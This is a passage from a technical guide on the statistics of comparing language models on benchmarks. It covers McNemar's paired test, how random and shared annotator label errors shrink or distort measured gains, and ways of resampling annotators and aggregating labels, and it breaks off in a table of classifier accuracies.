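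### The paired test

These formulas describe averages. On any one benchmark, luck can put a model ahead of an equally good one, so the gain needs a significance test. For two models marked right or wrong on the same items, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947:

1. Count the discordant items. In the worked example, the new model alone is right on 85 and the old one alone on 60.
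2. Assume that the models are equally good. Each of the 145 discordant items is then a coin toss between them, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √145 ≈ 12.0.
3. Divide the observed difference by this standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{85-60}{\sqrt{85+60}} \approx 2.08$$

4. Convert *z* into a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the models are equally good. Here it is about 0.04.

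A confidence interval is more informative. With *b* and *c* as the two discordant counts and *n* as the number of items, the standard error of the gain is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This comes to 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 4.9 points. The gain passes the conventional 5% threshold, but its size is very uncertain.

The normal approximation behind these figures is unreliable when there are few discordant items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, of which one method alone solves eight and the other alone solves one. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.02, but the exact p-value, which is the probability that nine fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly, is 0.04. The model-comparison library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer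 than 25 discordant items.

The exact p-value in the worked example is about 0.046, so the exact test and the approximation lead to the same conclusion there, but they sometimes disagree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Which side of 0.05 such a result falls on is not a sound basis for a decision.

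The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with up to 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons were too narrow as well, and bootstrapping didn't fix them. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and accept the usual formulas for those with thousands.

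### Why pairing matters

If we ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.865 \times 0.135}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The interval would run from −0.6 to 5.6 points and the p-value would be 0.11. The same gain would look like noise.

Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong. An unusually difficult set of passages lowers both models' scores, and most of that effect cancels when we compare the models item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' item scores. Outsiders can't do the paired calculation without the item-level results.

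An unpaired comparison in the worked example would need about 1.7 times as many items for the same precision. Kotawala found a median ratio of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired sample-size formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is a paired one.)

### Repeated runs, related items and multiple comparisons

The worked example uses one answer per model per item, so some of the 145 discordant items reflect randomness in the models' answers. Miller advises asking each question several times, averaging each model's marks on it, and computing the standard error from the differences between these averages. Five runs of 1,000 items don't count as 5,000 items, because answers to the same question are related.

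In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller shows that averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. This changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into variation between questions, which averaging can't remove.

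Wang has since measured how much averaging helps. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap must typically reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

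Wang also criticises error bars that come only from rerunning models, since these miss the noise from the choice of questions. They also miss label errors, because the labels, like the questions, stay the same in every run. A hundred runs would measure the gain precisely, but against the same faulty labels.

The test also assumes that items are independent, which is false if several claims refer to the same passage. Miller recommends standard errors that treat each group of related items as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error for a single model's score. In the worked example, an increase of only 6% in the standard error would push the p-value above 0.05.

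Kotawala applies a more demanding test, whether a benchmark has enough items to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size it displays. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark had too few items for four of the nine gaps between models adjacent in the ranking, and for six when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject. The worked example also has too few items, as it would need about 1,800.

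A p-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence if the developers made several comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. The analysis had to be unpaired because only overall scores were public, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. If the developers in the worked example had tried five new models and reported the best one, a simple correction would require a p-value below 0.01, and the gain would not be significant.

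*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this accounting to evaluations graded by language models. Messing found that ignoring the choice of grading model and prompt made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications.

### What random errors cost in items

A wrong label on a yes/no item can change which model is marked correct on a discordant item, but not whether the item is discordant. Random errors therefore shrink the measured gain but leave the noise in the paired test almost unchanged. This gives a simple formula for how much label errors weaken the test.

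For a small gain *δ* and a share *d* of discordant items, the number of items needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. Random errors leave *d* alone and multiply *δ* by 1 − 2*e*, so they multiply *n* by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². On a balanced task with two equally accurate annotators who err independently, (1 − 2*e*)² is kappa. Hence

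$$n_{\text{one annotator's labels}} = \frac{n_{\text{perfect labels}}}{\kappa}$$

At a kappa of 0.8, the benchmark needs 25% more items than it would with perfect labels. For the true gain of 2.8 points in the worked example, it needs about 1,800 items instead of 1,450. The 1,000 items are equivalent to 800 perfectly labelled ones.

The test needs more items if annotators guess on the hard ones. The gain is then multiplied by κ instead of √κ, so the number of items needed is multiplied by 1/κ². This assumes that the hard items have correct answers and that the models differ as often, and by as much, on them as on easy items.

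| Kappa | Items needed if errors are independent | Items needed if annotators guess on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 1,235 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,563 |
| 0.6 | 1,667 | 2,778 |
| 0.4 | 2,500 | 6,250 |

The 1/κ result has a counterpart in classical test theory. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the theory's original definition of reliability, which is the squared correlation between observed and true scores. For balanced yes/no labels with random errors, that correlation is 1 − 2*e*, so the labels' reliability equals kappa. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) show that when a psychological measure is unreliable, standardised differences between groups are multiplied by the square root of its reliability. The sample needed to detect such a difference therefore also grows in proportion to one over reliability. They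 wrote the paper partly because other researchers had claimed that poor reliability doesn't matter for comparing groups.

Misclassified outcomes also make differences harder to detect in clinical trials. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial with 2,512 patients that could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points with every outcome recorded correctly. If software misclassified 20% of outcomes in each direction, the smallest detectable difference would still be below 10 points. The shrinkage formula predicts about 5.4 / 0.6 = 9 points.

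The 1/κ shortcut can mislead when categories are skewed or annotators differ in skill. In the skewed version of the worked example, kappa is 0.44, which implies that the benchmark needs 2.3 times as many items. But the error rate is still 5.3%, so the correct multiplier for accuracy is still 1.25. If the two annotators differ in skill, the error rate of the gold labels could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the multiplier anywhere from 1 to 1.56. In either case, it's better to estimate the error rate of the gold labels directly and use 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

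The formula also helps with budgeting. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators would cut the penalty from 25% to about 3%, and would take 100 more labels in the worked example. Getting the same power from new items with one label each would take about 210 more. If each item had only one label already, the majority vote would take about 1,100 more labels. Adding items would then take far fewer labels, and would be the better choice if new items are easy to find. This comparison applies only to random errors.

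### Whether label noise needs its own margin

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose a separate safeguard, which is to accept a lead only if it is larger than the labels' coin flips could produce. They apply it to the 900 items on which the two annotators agreed, of which up to 125 could be lucky matches on hard items. The calculation imagines two models that are equally good on the easy items and match the label on each hard item half the time, independently of each other:

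1. On each hard item, the first model alone scores with probability 1/4, the second alone scores with probability 1/4, and otherwise they tie.
2. Over 125 such items, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of √(125/2) ≈ 7.9 items.
3. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts at least 95% of differences within about 4.5 standard deviations. That allows a chance difference of 35 items, or 3.9% of the 900.

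A sum of 125 independent coin flips is close to normally distributed, though, so two standard deviations are enough. This gives a limit of about 16 items, or 1.8%. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman mention this tighter limit in a footnote but use 35 in their main text.

In the worked example, with 200 guessed labels among the full 1,000 items, the limit on a chance difference is 45 items under Chebyshev's inequality and 20 under the normal approximation. The gain of 25 items exceeds only the second limit. Chebyshev's limit is far too strict here, since coin flips on 200 items would produce a lead of more than 45 less than once in 10,000 tries.

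It would also be wrong to add either margin to the confidence interval from the paired test, because that test already includes random label errors. It treats each of the 145 discordant items as a coin toss, whether the randomness comes from the item, the models' answers or the label. The test's margin is about 24 items, and random label errors account for part of it. If the errors are independent, their share of the variance is 4*e*(1 − *e*), which equals 1 − κ, or 20%. Alone, they would give the gain a standard deviation of about 5.4 items, compared with 12 from all sources. In Wang's terms, random label errors that are independent from item to item are part of the data noise.

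The margin is still useful in a few situations. Benchmark builders can calculate it before running any models to learn how small a gap their labels could support. It also accounts for uncertainty that error bars miss when they come only from rerunning the models. And it's a useful check on leaderboards where scores are close. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite eight programs for labelling parts of speech that scored between 97.10% and 97.33% on the same 130,000-word test set. They doubt that every reported improvement would be significant, even on a set that large.

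Both calculations give margins that are too narrow if errors come in batches. Suppose the first annotator misread one long document and mislabelled 20 claims about it. Those 20 errors would be closer to one independent error than to 20. Clustering the items by document would help, but it can't show how the gain would change with different annotators, because the data contain only one set of gold labels.

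### What kappa adds to the test

A second balanced benchmark could have the same 85-to-60 split but a kappa of only 0.4. If its label errors are random, the p-value is still 0.04, so the low kappa is no reason to dismiss the gain. Correcting for shrinkage would raise the estimated gain to 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.7. That estimate may be too high, because gains that reach significance on a weak benchmark tend to be overestimated by chance, and the correction also magnifies the overestimate.

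A high kappa doesn't strengthen a weak result either. If the split had been 80 to 65, the p-value would have been about 0.21, even with a kappa of 0.95. Kappa is most useful for planning the benchmark and for interpreting a failure to find a gain, since a low value means that the test had less power and could easily have missed a real one. The evidence for a gain has to come from the discordant items, and it depends on the label errors being random, which kappa can't establish.

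## Asking whether the gain would survive new annotators

The paired test shows how much the 2.5-point gain could vary with which items were sampled, but it uses only the first annotator's labels. Suppose, as before, that 45 of the 145 discordant items are among the 100 passages on which the annotators disagreed, and that the new model alone was right on 33 of these and the old model alone on 12. Scoring against the second annotator's labels would reverse the result on all 45 items. The new model alone would then be right on 64 discordant items and the old model alone on 81, leaving the new model 1.7 points behind.

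Kappa is 0.8 whichever annotator supplies the gold labels. If the 45 items had split 23 to 22 instead, switching annotators would have reduced the gain only from 2.5 points to 2.3. The gain is less secure when a model's answers tend to match one annotator's labels more than the other's.

### What a test over items leaves out

Most significance tests for benchmarks hold the labels fixed. Philippov and colleagues, for instance, use a bootstrap that resamples their 4,861 test items and recomputes both systems' accuracy each time, but every item keeps its gold label.

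Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, argue that McNemar's test doesn't suit comparisons in which the gold labels vary. Their claim is too strong if the labels vary only through independent slips, because the paired test's margin already includes those, though not the effect of an annotator's habits. Someone who reads "support" loosely will do so on every passage, so adding passages doesn't average the habit out.

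Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the gain from one annotator to another that comes from such habits. If *K* annotators each label an equal, random share of the items, the standard error of the gain is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}}$$

In the worked example, the standard error from the items is 1.2 points, so the 95% intervals would be:

| $\sigma_a$, in points | One annotator labels all 1,000 items | Ten annotators label 100 items each |
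|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| 1 | −0.6 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| 2 | −2.1 to 7.1 | −0.2 to 5.2 |

Dividing the work among ten people requires more training but no extra labels. With $\sigma_a$ at 1 point, it would cut the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.2. Keeping one annotator and labelling ten times as many items would cut it to 1.1, but would require 9,000 more labels. With one annotator, the standard error can't fall below 1 point, however many items are labelled.

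### Resampling annotators as well as items

Researchers can estimate the effect of annotators' habits if several people labelled the same items and the dataset records who gave each label. The procedure extends the ordinary bootstrap:

1. Draw as many items as the benchmark contains, at random with replacement.
2. Draw as many annotators as the project used, also with replacement, and take all their labels for the drawn items. Someone drawn twice counts as two people.
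3. Rebuild the gold labels from these annotators with the project's own rule, such as a majority vote.
4. Score both models against the rebuilt labels and record the gain.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded gains form the interval.

Suppose annotators A, B and C have labelled five items. One round might draw items 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 and annotators C, A and C:

| Item | A | B | C | Original gold | Rebuilt gold | Old model | New model |
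|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The new model gets four of these five items right under the original gold labels, and the old model gets two. Under the rebuilt labels, the new model gets two and the old model gets four. With a bootstrap over items alone, the new model would still have had a two-item lead in this round.

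The method is crude with only three annotators. In 78% of rounds, one of them is drawn at least twice and therefore decides every label, so the interval mostly reflects single annotators' labels and will tend to be too wide for a majority vote. With five annotators, one person decides every label in 29% of rounds. With two, as in the worked example, resampling adds little, and it's simpler to report the gain against each annotator's labels.

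Drawing whole annotators matters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) compared it with a shortcut that draws labels separately within each item and so loses track of who gave them. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations all rated for safety by the same 123 people, to simulate a good model and a worse one, which had 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 with the shortcut and 0.045 with whole annotators. When only 20% of the responses were altered, the difference was significant with the shortcut at 25,000 labels, but not with whole annotators even at 50,000.

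They found a similar effect in a collection of social media comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When each batch's annotators were kept together, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500. Both comparisons involve simulated models, and few public datasets identify annotators well enough for anyone to repeat them.

Wein and colleagues seem to favour a different method. They simulated test sets of 1,000 items with five numerical ratings each, for which they could calculate the true p-value, and tried six ways of resampling with eight metrics. Resampling the items and keeping all five ratings worked best overall. When the two models were nearly equal, this method's estimated p-value was off by 0.002 with the most favourable metric. Using only the first rating for each item gave an error of 0.063, which is larger than the 0.05 significance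 threshold.

But no annotator in this simulation rates more than one item. Each rating is an independent draw, so there are no annotator habits for resampling to capture. The result is a good reason to keep every label, but it doesn't show that resampling annotators is unnecessary when a few people have labelled the whole benchmark.

### More items or more labels per item

A project with a fixed budget can label many items once or fewer items several times. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted simulations to real datasets of numerical ratings and found that the better choice depends on the metric. For mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, it was often better to label fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at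 least 25 ratings per item to distinguish their two simulated models. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, labeling more items worked better.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to categories. Their simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between one and 500 labels per item. They scored models by accuracy against the majority label and by total variation, which measures how far a model's spread of answers is from the spread of human answers. The smallest budgets that detected the worse of two simulated models were:

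| Dataset | Accuracy: budget (labels per item) | Total variation: budget (labels per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best on every dataset except the one with 12 categories. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels in total, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one label per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100.

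The recommendations for total variation need more caution. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers eight items, and 250 labels with 240 per item covers only one. That can work in the simulation because the worse model is slightly off on almost every item. Real models do better on some items and worse on others, so the result on an eight-item benchmark would depend mostly on which items the builders picked.

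The accuracy results also have a weakness. The simulation gives each model as many answers per item as there are human labels, then scores the majority answer. Adding labels therefore also adds model answers, and the majority vote hides the worse model's mistakes. An ordinary benchmark takes one answer per item from each model, so extra labels would only make the gold labels less noisy.

Still, other evidence also favours more items when measuring accuracy. With random label errors, the earlier budget calculation favoured labelling new items over relabelling old ones when each item had only one label. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating *n* documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many twice. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the *Forest vs Tree* findings as favouring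 more items for measuring the majority answer and more annotators for capturing the range of opinion.

*Forest vs Tree* and the study by Homan and colleagues both treat labels as independent across items, so neither can show how many annotators a project needs. For a yes/no benchmark scored by accuracy, a sensible plan is to label most items once, spread them over ten or more annotators, and have several people label a random subset to measure agreement and each annotator's habits.

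### When the annotators come from another pool

Resampling covers only annotators like those who did the work, so it can't show how the gain would have looked with a different pool, such as experts instead of crowd workers. Jha (2026) studied this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. For each comparison, two crowd workers and two screened experts each chose the better answer or called a tie.

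The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so an expert "majority" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided this by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Despite perfect agreement within each pool, the pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 similar comparisons from another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

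The six models ranked the same under both pools' labels in both datasets. On the full MultiPref data, where tie-breaking matters, four of the five rules that Jha considered also left the ranking unchanged. The fifth, which Jha had not used for the leaderboard, changed the ranks of four models.

Jha then asked how reassuring an unchanged ranking should be. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. From these shifts, Jha estimates that the gap between two models changes with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. The estimated chance that at least one model on a leaderboard changes rank is 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten and 0.9997 with 20.

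The estimated 0.28 chance of at least one swap is probably too low for the actual leaderboard. Two of its models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap can't be lower than 38%. The 0.28 assumes six evenly spaced models, and applying the same method to the actual gaps gives about 0.6. Jha reports that a bootstrap of the real data also gave 28%, but it redraws items and not annotators, so it doesn't estimate how often new annotators would change the ranking.

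The estimates for larger leaderboards assume even spacing too, and they assume that shifts are independent and roughly normal. Jha had only six models to check this on. The unanimous items are also probably easier than the rest.

Two unanimous pairs from the same pool would also sometimes contradict each other. Suppose everyone in both pools has a 70% chance of preferring answer A to answer B on some item. Two unanimous pairs would then pick opposite winners 26% of the time. Jha's data has only two people per pool, which is too few to distinguish this sort of luck from a real difference between experts and crowd workers. Either way, perfect agreement between two annotators is weak evidence of what a different pair would say.

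If changing the annotator pool shifted the worked example's models as much as it shifted Jha's, a 2.5-point gain would have about a 17% chance of reversing under a new pool. The builders could check this directly by having experts relabel only the 145 passages that the two models answered differently, without seeing the models' answers. The other passages don't affect the gain on a yes/no benchmark.

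### Majority vote or a model of the annotators

Projects with several labels per item can also change how they combine them. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's errors, as Dawid and Skene did, but scores responses by their probability of being correct instead of choosing a single label. A model's response with an estimated 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 points. A majority vote would give it either one point or zero, and losing one annotator could change the score from one to the other.

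They call a ranking stable if it stays the same when some annotators are removed at random. The clearest improvement was on MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had judged six models and were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. When annotators were removed, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 under majority vote, 0.223 under the original Dawid and Skene method and 0.197 under STABLEVAL.

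With all annotators included, STABLEVAL and majority vote ranked the six models identically, but the gaps between models differed. Claude-v1 led Vicuna-13b by 26.6 points under majority vote and by 15.6 under STABLEVAL. Anyone who reports the size of a gain should therefore say how the labels were combined, even if the ranking is not in doubt.

The method made no difference to stability on two other datasets, ConvAbuse and QAGS, where every ranking was perfectly stable. Each compares only two systems, with a wide gap between them. On MSLR, a set of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503). In simulations with only three labels per item, its scores were also further from the truth than majority vote scores. STABLEVAL seems worth using when many annotators disagree a lot, but hard to justify for a typical project with two or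 three annotators.

Stability is also a limited goal, since a method that ignored the annotators would be perfectly stable. Like the original Dawid and Skene method, STABLEVAL can't detect a mistake that most annotators share.

### When people disagree for good reason

Majority votes and error models assume that each item has one correct label, so annotators who give a different one are wrong. This assumption fits the worked example fairly well, since a passage usually either supports a claim or doesn't. It fits less well when the question is whether a joke is offensive, because two careful people can sincerely give different answers. The opposing view is that disagreement carries information about how people differ, which a single gold label discards.

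*From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes a way to tell which view suits a dataset. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are acceptable, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation in their verdicts comes from each source. If most of it comes from the items, some items are hard for everyone, and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If most of it comes from individual annotators, or from pairs who consistently accept each other's labels, people are probably applying different standards.

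The same work analyses 500 items on which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They explained their labels and, two months later, reviewed them without knowing whose they were. A typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of labels but later rejected only about 7% of their own, so many departures seem to be considered opinions. The 7% figure is rough (95% interval 2% to 21%), but plain mistakes also occur, and treating all disagreement as information would excuse careless labelling.

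If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, a gain is real when the new model gives the correct answer more often than the old one. Labels from new annotators are then another measurement of the same correct answers, and a gain that disappears when they relabel the items probably came from the first annotators' mistakes.

If annotators disagree because their opinions differ, a gain is real only relative to some group of people. In the worked example, suppose the 45 disputed discordant items were matters of opinion on which the relevant public favours the first annotator's answer 60 to 40. A model that gives the majority's answer agrees with 60% of people, and one that gives the minority's answer agrees with 40%, so each of these items should count as 0.2 of an item instead of a whole one. The new model's 21-item lead on them then shrinks to 4.2 items. Adding its four-item lead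 on the agreed items gives a total gain of 0.8 points instead of 2.5.

Accuracy can also fail to show a gain of this sort. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a model that predicts a 60% share is closer to the true share than one that predicts 100%, but both match the majority label, so they get the same accuracy score. Detecting the difference takes many labels per item. An estimate of that 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five labels, and still has a standard error of 5 points with 100.

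The choice of annotator group can decide the result. Suppose the new model gains six points against the labels of younger annotators and loses one against those of older annotators. If the benchmark draws equally on both, the average gain will be 2.5 points, which describes neither group. More annotators would make that average more precise, but the builders would still have to decide whose judgement the benchmark is meant to represent.

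## When annotators agree on the wrong label

Resampling annotators shows how much a gain depends on the passages they disagree on. It can't show the effect of a mistake that every annotator makes, because each new set of labels repeats it. A model that has learned the same mistake gains a point each time it makes that mistake.

### A gain made of shared mistakes

Suppose both annotators in the worked example overlook the word "not" in 50 passages. Each of these passages contradicts its claim, but both annotators answer yes, so the gold label is yes. Every other gold label is correct. The new model relies on wording shared by the passage and the claim, and also answers yes on 35 of the 50 passages, while the old model answers yes on 10. The models are equally accurate on the other 950 passages.

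| Number of passages | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 with correct labels | 830 | 830 | 0 |
| Matches the wrong label on the other 50 | 10 | 35 | +25 |
| **Score against the gold labels** | **840** | **865** | **+25** |
| Gives the true answer on those 50 | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| **Truly right** | **870** | **845** | **−25** |

The benchmark shows a gain of 2.5 points, but the new model is really 2.5 points worse. The paired test can't detect this because it treats the gold labels as correct. If the models were scored against the true answers, the discordant counts would swap from 85 and 60 to 60 and 85, and the same p-value of 0.04 would be evidence for the old model.

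Kappa doesn't reveal these mistakes either, since all 50 count as agreements. If both annotators had noticed every "not", 50 passages would move from the yes/yes cell of their table to the no/no cell. Every label in the benchmark would then be correct, but observed agreement would still be 0.90 and kappa would fall slightly, from 0.800 to 0.798.

### How far shared errors can move a gain

To calculate the worst case, let *e* be the share of gold labels that are wrong, and let $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ be the shares of all items on which the label is wrong and the new or old model, respectively, matches it.

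1. Where the label is correct, matching it means being right, so these items add the same amount to the observed gain and the true gain.
2. Where a yes/no label is wrong, matching it means being wrong. These items add $r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$ to the observed gain and subtract the same amount from the true gain.
3. The two gains therefore differ by twice that amount:

$$\text{true gain} = \text{observed gain} - 2\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

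4. At worst, the new model matches every wrong label and the old model matches none, so

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{observed gain} - 2e$$

The equation in the third step applies only to yes/no items. The bound also holds for items with more options, because correcting one label can't change the difference between two models' scores by more than two items.

If 5% of labels are wrong, an observed gain of 2.5 points could hide a true loss of up to 7.5 points. The bound guarantees a real improvement on these items only if the error rate is below half the observed gain, which here means below 1.25%, or at most 12 wrong labels. At an error rate of about 6%, the estimate for ImageNet and CoNLL-2003, only gains above about 12 points would guarantee a real improvement.

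Few models will come near the worst case. If neither model has learned the annotators' mistakes, $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ will be similar and mostly cancel out. But the gain in the worked example disappears if the new model reproduces 13 more wrong labels than the old one, which is much more plausible than reproducing all 50.

### Why more votes may not help

Adding annotators is the usual remedy for label errors, and it works well when the errors are independent. If each annotator mislabels 5.3% of passages and yes and no are equally common, the odds that yes is correct are about 320 to 1 when two annotators both say yes, and about 1.8 million to 1 when five do. But if everyone in the annotator pool overlooks the "not" in those 50 passages, at least 5% of the unanimous labels are wrong, however many of them label each passage.

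Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, a method of quality control for labels, prove that when a bias persists across annotators, a method that treats their judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. More review doesn't always help. Suppose a reviewer sees the existing label and either passes or fails it. If the reviewer is just as likely to pass a wrong label that the bias favours as a correct one, no number of such reviews can show which kind of label it is. Asking someone for a fresh label can help in some of these cases, though presumably not if that person reads as hastily as the earlier annotators did.

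Their method estimates the chance that a label is correct jointly with the chance that a shared bias is present. In simulations where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of quality control by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating the two separately. The saving is modest, and using the method requires knowing in advance how the bias affects judgments, which the benchmark's builders are usually trying to find out.

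### Random errors and over-used labels in simulation

Reidsma and Carletta tested what different kinds of annotator error do to a model's measured accuracy. With real data nobody knows the true labels, so they simulated a world in which they did:

1. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a true label. The feature had five possible values, and there were five labels, each covering 17% to 25% of the items.
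2. They altered some of the labels to imitate a human annotator's errors. In one set of simulations the errors were random. In the other, the annotator over-used the least common label.
3. They trained a neural network to predict the altered labels from the feature, using 2,000 items.
4. They scored the network on the remaining 1,000 items twice, once against the altered labels, as a real project would, and once against the true ones.

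They repeated this for 200 levels of error, with kappa between two simulated annotators ranging from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of relationship between the feature and the true label.

When the label errors were random, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so the network largely ignored them, even when kappa was very low. It was then marked wrong for correct answers on test items that had been mislabeled.

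Over-use of a label had the opposite effect. The network learned to over-use the same label, and the test labels rewarded it for doing so. Below a certain kappa, measured accuracy was higher than true accuracy. That turning point depended on how strongly the feature predicted the true label, which Reidsma and Carletta measured with Cramér's phi, a statistic similar to a correlation:

| Relationship between feature and true label | Kappa below which measured accuracy was too high |
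|---|---|
| Very strong (0.45) | About 0.55 |
| Strong (0.32) or moderate (0.20) | Within the range that researchers usually tolerate, 0.67 to 0.8 |
| Weak (0.06) | Sometimes above 0.8 |

A kappa of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that good measured performance is real. Krippendorff's 0.8 rule was meant for correlations, and Reidsma and Carletta argue that errors affect classifiers differently. Krippendorff also limited the rule to cases where disagreement is random, a caveat that language researchers mostly ignored. No single threshold can be right for every dataset, because the agreement needed depends on the strength of the relationship being learned, which researchers don't know in a real project.

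The simulation is simple and measures one model's accuracy, not the gap between two models. If both models had trained on labels from the same annotator, both scores would be too high, but the gain might be about right. The risk is greatest when only the new model has trained on labels from the benchmark's own annotators. Kappa fell in the simulation as over-use increased, but it wouldn't fall if the annotators made their mistakes on the same items, as they did with the overlooked "not".

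Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This can't work when there are only two labels to choose from, because one annotator's label on a disputed item always determines the other's. With more categories, it could reveal, say, that one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, but the test has to account for the two labels never matching. For anything more complicated, they recommend simulating the kind and amount of error that the researchers suspect.

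Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose testing only on the items annotators agree on. This removes much of the damage when one annotator has an unusual habit, but errors the annotators share become a slightly larger fraction of the test set. In the example above, all 50 wrong labels are among the 900 agreements, so dropping the 100 disagreements would raise the share of wrong labels from 5.0% to 5.6%.

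### Classifiers that fit one annotator

Reidsma and op den Akker (2008), in *Exploiting ‘Subjective’ Annotations*, observed something similar with real annotators. In recordings of design meetings, three people had classified remarks beginning with "yeah", for instance as agreement with a proposal or as a mere sign of listening. On a meeting that all three had labelled, alpha between pairs of annotators was only 0.36 to 0.45. Reidsma and op den Akker trained one classifier on each person's labels and tested it on labels from all three. With the annotators renamed A, B and C, the accuracies were:

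| Classifier trained on | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels | Tested on C's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| B's labels | 59% | 68% | 48% |
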